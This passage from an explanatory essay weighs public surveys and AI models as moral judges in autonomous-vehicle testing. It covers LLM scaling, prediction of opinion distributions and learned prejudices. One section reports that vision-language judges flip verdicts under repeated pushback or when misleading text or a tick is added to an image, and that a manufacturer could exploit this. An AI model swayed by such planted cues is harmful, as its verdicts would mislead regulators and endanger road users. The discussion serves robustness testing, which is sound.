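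The two accuracy figures are also hard to compare, because one is a test result and the other is a peak. The peak can't be a simple share of the same 40 scenarios, since it falls between 90% (36 correct answers) and 92.5% (37 correct answers). A second version of the module, based on a rule of always staying on course, learned its task reliably, but a module that ignored its input would also succeed at that task.

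Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply only to these two raters. If the public were evenly divided on a question, two people picked at random would still agree half the time, so even complete agreement between the raters would be little evidence of what most people think.

### Language models as judges

Large language models have absorbed far more human opinion than two raters could supply. In January 2026, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* compared 75 model configurations with the Moral Machine's human averages. For each one, the study calculated the overall distance D from the human figures across the nine attributes. Larger models were closer:

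D ∝ S^−0.10

where S is the number of parameters, a measure of a model's size. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50). Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

This distance counts every departure from the average as an error. A model that ignored age, as the German code requires, would be 0.49 away from the human average even if it matched every other preference exactly. A regulator might still consider its judgements better than those of a model closer to the average.

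A tester may also want to know how divided people are. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the distribution of people's answers in 20 collections of questions, including the Moral Machine. A model scores 0 if it does no better than assuming that every answer is equally common, and 100 if it predicts perfectly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. For example, if people split 80–20 on a question, predicting a 62–38 split would score about 40. Models did worse on moral dilemmas than on ordinary opinion surveys. More recent models may do better.

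Training a language model to be an assistant improved its predictions of people's answers where people largely agreed, but made its predictions worse where they were divided. For a question with two answers, the training made predictions worse when the split was closer than roughly 76–24. Assistants are therefore likely to be least reliable on disputed cases, which are the ones a tester most needs to recognise.

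A model that copies people's choices will also copy their prejudices. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a very small model on Moral Machine data. It predicted the user's choice in 77% of new scenarios. They then measured how each type of character changed the probability that the model would choose to save a group, after allowing for group size. A pregnant woman raised the probability by 12 percentage points. A criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4. A car that passed a test scored in this way could be treating an old woman as less worth saving than a cat, even though the model may accurately predict what users click.

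### Judges that change their minds

Models that interpret images could in principle judge a test directly from a recording. To be useful, they would have to give the same verdict whenever the morally relevant facts are the same.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this with 23 vision-language models in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (January 2026). Their images and questions covered 13 general moral topics and were not specific to driving. They tried five ways of pushing a model to change its judgement without changing the moral facts, and on average the judgement flipped 40.3% of the time. Repeatedly telling the model it was wrong changed nearly 60% of judgements.

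Nobody needs to argue with the judge in a driving test, so the changes to the images are more relevant. Writing a misleading justification on the image flipped about 25% of judgements, and adding a simple symbol such as a tick or a cross flipped about 12%. Streets are full of text and symbols, and a judge that passed a close overtake because of a green tick on a passing van would be useless. A manufacturer that knew of the weakness could also exploit it.

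A tester can check for this with a metamorphic relation, by adding the tick to a recording with a plain van and seeing whether the verdict stays the same.

### Agreement with an average

A consistent judge that always matched the public average could still be wrong. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if people had to choose between Black and white pedestrians in the Moral Machine. The averages might well show a racial bias, but that wouldn't make a car with the same bias acceptable, or even mean that people wanted to share the road with one.

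Averages also give little weight to small groups. If 2% of respondents use wheelchairs, the other 98% almost entirely determine the result, even on how close a car may pass to a wheelchair, where wheelchair users have the most experience of the danger. Separate tests for each group of stakeholders would at least make the objections of small groups visible.

Sometimes there is no coherent majority view to agree with. Suppose a car has to hit a wall, a cyclist or a pedestrian, and the public divides into three equal groups. From most to least preferred, the first group ranks the options wall, cyclist, pedestrian; the second ranks them cyclist, pedestrian, wall; and the third ranks them pedestrian, wall, cyclist. Two-thirds then prefer the wall to the cyclist, two-thirds prefer the cyclist to the pedestrian, and two-thirds prefer the pedestrian to the wall. Whichever the car hits, two-thirds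 of the public would have preferred the same alternative. A single dilemma in the Moral Machine could not reveal such a cycle because it offered only two outcomes.

### Where surveys can help

Public judgement can still be useful to a tester. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual reality with written surveys, says that dilemma studies can show where people's intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations, though they aren't a blueprint for how cars should behave.

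Surveys can also identify judgements that almost everyone shares. The preference for people over animals was strong in both the Moral Machine's dilemmas and its sliders, and it is consistent with German guidance. A tester could reasonably fail a car that hits a person to spare a boar without first settling any deeper question. Support for saving more lives appears across all three survey methods, but people who favour this in general may not accept killing a bystander on the pavement to do so, so researchers would have to ask about that separately.

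Where people disagree, or change their answers with the wording, the tester can record what the car did and mark the case as disputed. For example, the tester could issue a verdict only when at least 90% of people agree under every reasonable wording. Bigman and Gray's two studies would then support a rule against considering gender, but not a rule against considering fitness, because agreement on fitness was 88.8% with the second wording. The threshold is arbitrary, and the law may forbid considering fitness anyway, but publishing a threshold would stop a tester from presenting a narrow majority's view as a settled moral rule.

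Disputed cases can also matter to regulators. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that decides against giving children special protection will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. The likely backlash is a good reason to prepare the explanation in advance, but it isn't evidence that the decision is wrong.

### Evidence that would justify relying on surveys more

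A survey meant to supply verdicts should use a representative sample, with enough cyclists, older people and disabled people to report each group's answers separately. It should offer equal treatment and "no preference" as options, and randomly vary the wording. It should also describe realistic chances of injury and include routine manoeuvres, such as a car passing a cyclist at different distances. If the same people gave the same answers a few months later, and whether they imagined themselves as passengers or pedestrians, a tester would have much better grounds for treating those answers as a standard.

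People's considered judgements may deserve more weight than their first reactions, but a short discussion may not be enough to change them. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, had 217 students discuss in groups of three whether a car should put passengers first, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. In some groups, one member was secretly an AI. The AI affected how people argued, but their final choices depended mainly on their initial views. Longer discussions, with evidence about injuries and a chance to hear from people at risk, might have more effect. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes another approach, which combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement.

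An automated judge would need separate evidence that it can predict public judgement. Its developers should compare its predictions with the answers of a new sample of people on new driving scenarios, and check whether it predicts how divided people are as well as which answer is more common. It should also be able to return "disputed" instead of choosing a side. Until then, a tester could use it to pick out recordings for people to review from among thousands, provided that people also review a random selection of the rest to find out what it misses.
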